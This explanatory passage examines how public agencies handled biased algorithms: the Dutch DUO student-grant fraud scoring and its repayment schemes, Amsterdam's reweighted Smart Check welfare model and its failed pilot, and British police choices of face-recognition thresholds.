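State enforcement is limited because a company can fix its product for customers in one state and leave it unchanged in the next, though a vendor may find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere. Meta has also been challenged again under local law. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued the company in Washington, D.C., over evidence that it steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users. The evidence came from another outside audit by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, and it concerned education ads, which the 2022 settlement doesn't cover.

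## What happens when a government's own system is found to be biased?

Governments have responded to bias in their own systems in very different ways. The Dutch government stopped using an algorithm that helped pick students for fraud checks and is repaying the students it fined. Amsterdam dropped a welfare-fraud model after a three-month trial. British police chiefs switched their face recognition to a fairer setting, then switched back within about a month because the fairer setting produced fewer leads.

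### What outsiders can demand from a public agency

People usually can't avoid a public agency's system. A job applicant who distrusts one employer's hiring tool can apply to another employer, but a student can't get a state grant from another ministry. Agencies therefore don't lose customers over a biased system, and most of the pressure on them comes from the law, politics and the press.

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request government records of a kind that a company could keep secret. ProPublica got its COMPAS scores this way. In January 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the code and documents behind its welfare model, and the city handed them over immediately. This was unusual, as Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere, according to its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare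 fraud algorithm*.

Courts can rule that a government's use of a system is unlawful. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for benefit fraud. That August, the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by failing to check whether its live face recognition was biased by race or sex. The man who brought the case didn't have to prove that the software was biased, because British public bodies have to consider equality in advance.

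National auditors can examine systems that nobody has complained about. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit looked at nine government algorithms and found that six didn't meet its basic requirements. Parliaments can question ministers and make them publish what their departments know.

Even then, there may be no audit to disclose. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

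### How DUO chose students to investigate

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a grant that is about €2,000 a year larger. Some claim it while still living at home. In 2011 a minister estimated that this fraud cost tens of millions of euros a year, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. From 2012 the student finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm to help decide which students to check.

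The algorithm was a simple set of rules with no machine learning. It gave students up to 180 points based on their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Vocational students, younger students and those with an address near their parents' got more points, and anyone with 60 or more counted as high-risk. DUO's staff then chose whom to investigate. An investigation could include a home visit and questions to the neighbours.

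The staff applied their own criteria. They treated living with a brother or an aunt as a warning sign, although students who did so were entitled to the larger grant, according to DutchNews' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). They also considered whether someone lived in a student house. Correcting only the points system would therefore have left part of the problem in place.

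DUO missed an early chance to find the bias in 2021, when a student with a Turkish background filed an official complaint because he suspected that DUO had singled him out. DutchNews' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that DUO did nothing about the complaint until the broadcaster NOS got in touch two years later. By then, reporters had spoken to 32 lawyers for accused students and found that students from ethnic minorities were accused noticeably more often. This didn't prove discrimination, since students who hire lawyers may not be typical, but it led the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, to halt the algorithm and order an investigation.

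### What the audit of DUO measured

DUO didn't record students' ethnic background, so it couldn't compare groups using its own files. It asked the national statistics office, which records where people and their parents were born, for totals covering each combination of education, age and distance. This let auditors study the disparity without DUO receiving a list of students by origin. The nonprofit Algorithm Audit used these totals for its first audit and found that the process disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, meaning they or at least one parent were born outside Europe.

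Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, then tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. Several of them worked for Algorithm Audit. They used software to divide the 214,599 students who had received a risk score in 2014 into clusters with very different rates of high-risk ratings. They estimated the background of the students in each cluster only afterwards, using the official totals.

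| Cluster | Share of students | Rated high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students living near their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |

If background made no difference within each cluster, these figures imply that DUO would have rated roughly 28% of students with a non-European background as high-risk, compared with 18% of other students. The real gap was probably wider, since students within a cluster also differed in how close they lived to their parents.

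The audit couldn't establish whether students with high scores cheated more often, because DUO had checked only 3,179 of the students in the data and hadn't picked them at random. But European law doesn't require a comparison of cheating rates to start a case. A neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage counts as indirect discrimination unless the organisation using it can show that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. DUO had used its criteria for more than ten years without such a justification.

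### The apology and the repayments

In March 2024 Dijkgraaf apologised on behalf of the government. That November his successor, Eppo Bruins, announced that about 10,000 people would get back their fines and the grant money that DUO had reclaimed. The plan set aside €47 million for them and €14 million to run the scheme, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*. The €47 million comes to an average of about €4,700 per person.

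The offer covers everyone DUO fined under the programme since 2012. Some of them presumably broke the rules and will get their money back anyway. The alternative was to make each student prove, up to 12 years later, where they had lived or why DUO had picked them, which many innocent students would have been unable to do.

Payment has been slow because DUO calculates each amount individually. It paid the first €200,000 to several dozen students in February 2025 and warned the others that the operation might take several years. Its letters to them didn't mention the discrimination.

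Repaying fines does not compensate students who went through a home visit and were cleared. In April 2026 the government therefore offered students who had undergone discriminatory checks up to €2,000 on top of any repayments, and set aside €80 million for these payments, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. That is enough to pay 40,000 people the full amount. Together, the two schemes cost €141 million, as much as several years of the fraud that DUO was trying to prevent.

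### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of scandal by testing for bias before launch. Its model, Smart Check, screened welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. An investigator could then ask for the applicant's bank statements, call them in for a meeting or visit their home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers had.

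The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. It had learned from the city's past investigations, so it could have picked up any bias in how caseworkers judged people. The city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

Lighthouse Reports couldn't see individual records because of data protection law. It designed its own tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the totals broadly agreed with its internal reports. They show how much the original model's bias depended on the choice of measure:

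| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows bias against Dutch applicants. This is the same conflict as in the COMPAS dispute, but here the city had to choose a measure before it used the model on anyone. It chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the last row was more about the model's efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups.

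### What reweighting changed, and what the pilot found

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, the method described earlier for hiring. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave those with Western nationalities more weight and those with non-Western nationalities less. It did the opposite among applicants who hadn't deserved investigation. It didn't try to correct other disparities.

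| | Who was more often wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model, on past applications | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; non-Western applicants, almost twice as often as Western ones | Men |
| Reweighted model, on past applications | Western and non-Western applicants almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

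On past applications, the repair worked for the groups it was meant to help. However, full-time parents with nothing to investigate were already more likely than other people to be flagged, and the repair widened that gap.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on every new application, this time with real consequences. Most of the biases reversed. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than the caseworkers' investigations. The city shelved the model in late November.

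The system probably flagged too many people for investigation because its cut-off was suited to its training data. More than half of the cases in that data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. The city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the cut-off.

The reversal of the biases is harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, or caseworkers may have judged flagged cases differently when their decisions had consequences. Three months of applications may also have been too small a sample to rule out chance. If the city had kept adjusting the weights after each result, it might have been correcting for noise.

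Amsterdam did most of what researchers recommend, but its test on past applications still failed to predict how the system would perform on live ones. The pilot exposed the failure within months, which is much better than the 11 years it took at DUO, but people were wrongly flagged that summer in the process.

### British police and the choice of threshold

British police can compare a photo of a suspect, such as a CCTV image, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, using software from Cognitec. A trained operator examines any possible matches before passing one to an investigator.

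The government paid the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. The key measure was the rate of false matches in searches for people who weren't in the database. At one of the lower thresholds tested, the rate was 0.04% for white people (about 1 search in 2,500), 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (about 1 in 18), according to a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Black women had the highest rate, which at some settings was almost 100 times that of white women.

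At the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Citing internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month.

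At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have meant about 10,500 fewer searches returning a possible match. Some of those matches would have been right, and a missed match can leave a dangerous person free. But the percentages don't show how many, so they aren't enough to judge whether the higher threshold was worth it. Police could have checked by following up a random sample of the matches that only the lower threshold produced. If few of them led to the right person, the higher threshold would have saved officers' time as well as protecting innocent people.

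The data protection regulator, the ICO, could have questioned the reversal, but nobody told it about the bias until late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), since the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office published the test results in December 2025. It acknowledged a bias "in a limited set of circumstances", but neither it nor the police chiefs would tell reporters which threshold was in use.

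### What has changed by late 2026

The Home Office defended continued use of the software by saying that officers check every match, and asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how they do this. The inspectors' report, published in November 2026, undermines that defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one without enough other evidence. In a few cases, officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

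Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports these figures from the inspection in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The stricter threshold had produced matches in only 14% of searches, so police almost certainly weren't using it.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, which had earlier advertised its good results in NIST's tests. The National Physical Laboratory tested this algorithm too and, according to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), found settings that combined high accuracy with no significant difference between demographic groups. The Home Office planned to try the algorithm in operation in early 2026 and bring it into service that year. It hasn't published results from live use.

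The new algorithm will help only if police keep it at those settings. The Home Office says that police can change them nationally "as a matter of operational policy", which is how the earlier correction was reversed. On November 4, 2026, the government announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition and an independent body with power to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). If the law required police to tell that body before changing a threshold, and to publish the effect on each group, they would find it harder to reverse a correction quietly.

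Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after a study suggested racial bias. The force worked with the supplier on the software, sought a further academic assessment and revised its procedures before saying it was ready to restart, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

Nobody knows how many people the national database search has harmed. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from it by November 2025, but there is no count of the people police questioned because of a false match. The inspectors found that police don't always record their searches. Without records, a British compensation scheme would have no list of affected people to start from, whereas DUO had a list of the students it had fined and could write to them.

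### How typical are these cases?

In 2022, Joanna Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab published *Automating Public Services*, which covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The most common reasons included agencies' own doubts about whether a system worked, criticism from campaigners and the press, and legal challenges. Most cancellations had more than one cause.

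Amsterdam fits that pattern because its model was both biased and ineffective, so the case doesn't show what the city would have done with a biased model that caught more fraud. The British police faced a choice closer to that one. They considered their software effective, and they kept the bias.

*The Fall of an Algorithm*, a 2024 paper by Nari Johnson and colleagues, analysed 40 cases in which companies or public bodies abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. The paper divides the process into six phases. Someone discovers a harm, diagnoses its cause and tells others about it. Critics and the organisation then argue about it, the organisation decides what to do, and it shuts the system down. The phases can repeat, and a campaign can stall at any of them.

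DUO's case stalled at the start because the agency didn't look into the student's 2021 complaint. Once reporters had collected enough cases, the minister stopped the algorithm within weeks. In Britain, the bias had been found and diagnosed by September 2024, and the delay since then has been in deciding what to do about it.

Both studies include only systems that someone stopped, so they can't show how often a finding of bias leads to withdrawal. Suppose auditors find bias in 200 public systems, and agencies withdraw 40 of them, 30 after press coverage. A study of those 40 would find press coverage in three-quarters of cases, which makes coverage look effective. But if the press also covered 120 of the 160 systems that stayed in use, the systems it covered were no more likely to be withdrawn than the rest. Researchers would need to follow every system with a published finding of bias, including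 those, like the police search, that are still running.

### Withdrawal or repair?

Withdrawing a system is easier to verify than repairing it, and it stops the system's errors immediately. But, as with hiring tools, whatever replaces the system may be biased too. Amsterdam's caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men before the model existed, and dropping the model did nothing to correct that. The city knew this only because it had tested the caseworkers for comparison, and most agencies that withdraw a system have no such baseline.

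An agency in DUO's position could choose people to check at random. Random checks treat groups alike on average, and they show how common fraud is in each group, which DUO's targeted checks couldn't. They also waste more visits on people who have done nothing wrong. If 2% of students cheat, about 98 of every 100 random visits will find nothing. Running a small random sample alongside any targeted checks would be a reasonable compromise, because it would show whether the targeting was justified.

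Repair makes more sense when the agency needs the system and a better version exists, as seems to be true of the police search. Of the three cases, only Britain's had an independent laboratory test the replacement before anyone used it. But that test used stored photos, and Amsterdam's reweighted model had also done well on stored data. The police will need to measure false matches by ethnic group and sex in live searches, at the threshold officers use, and publish the results.
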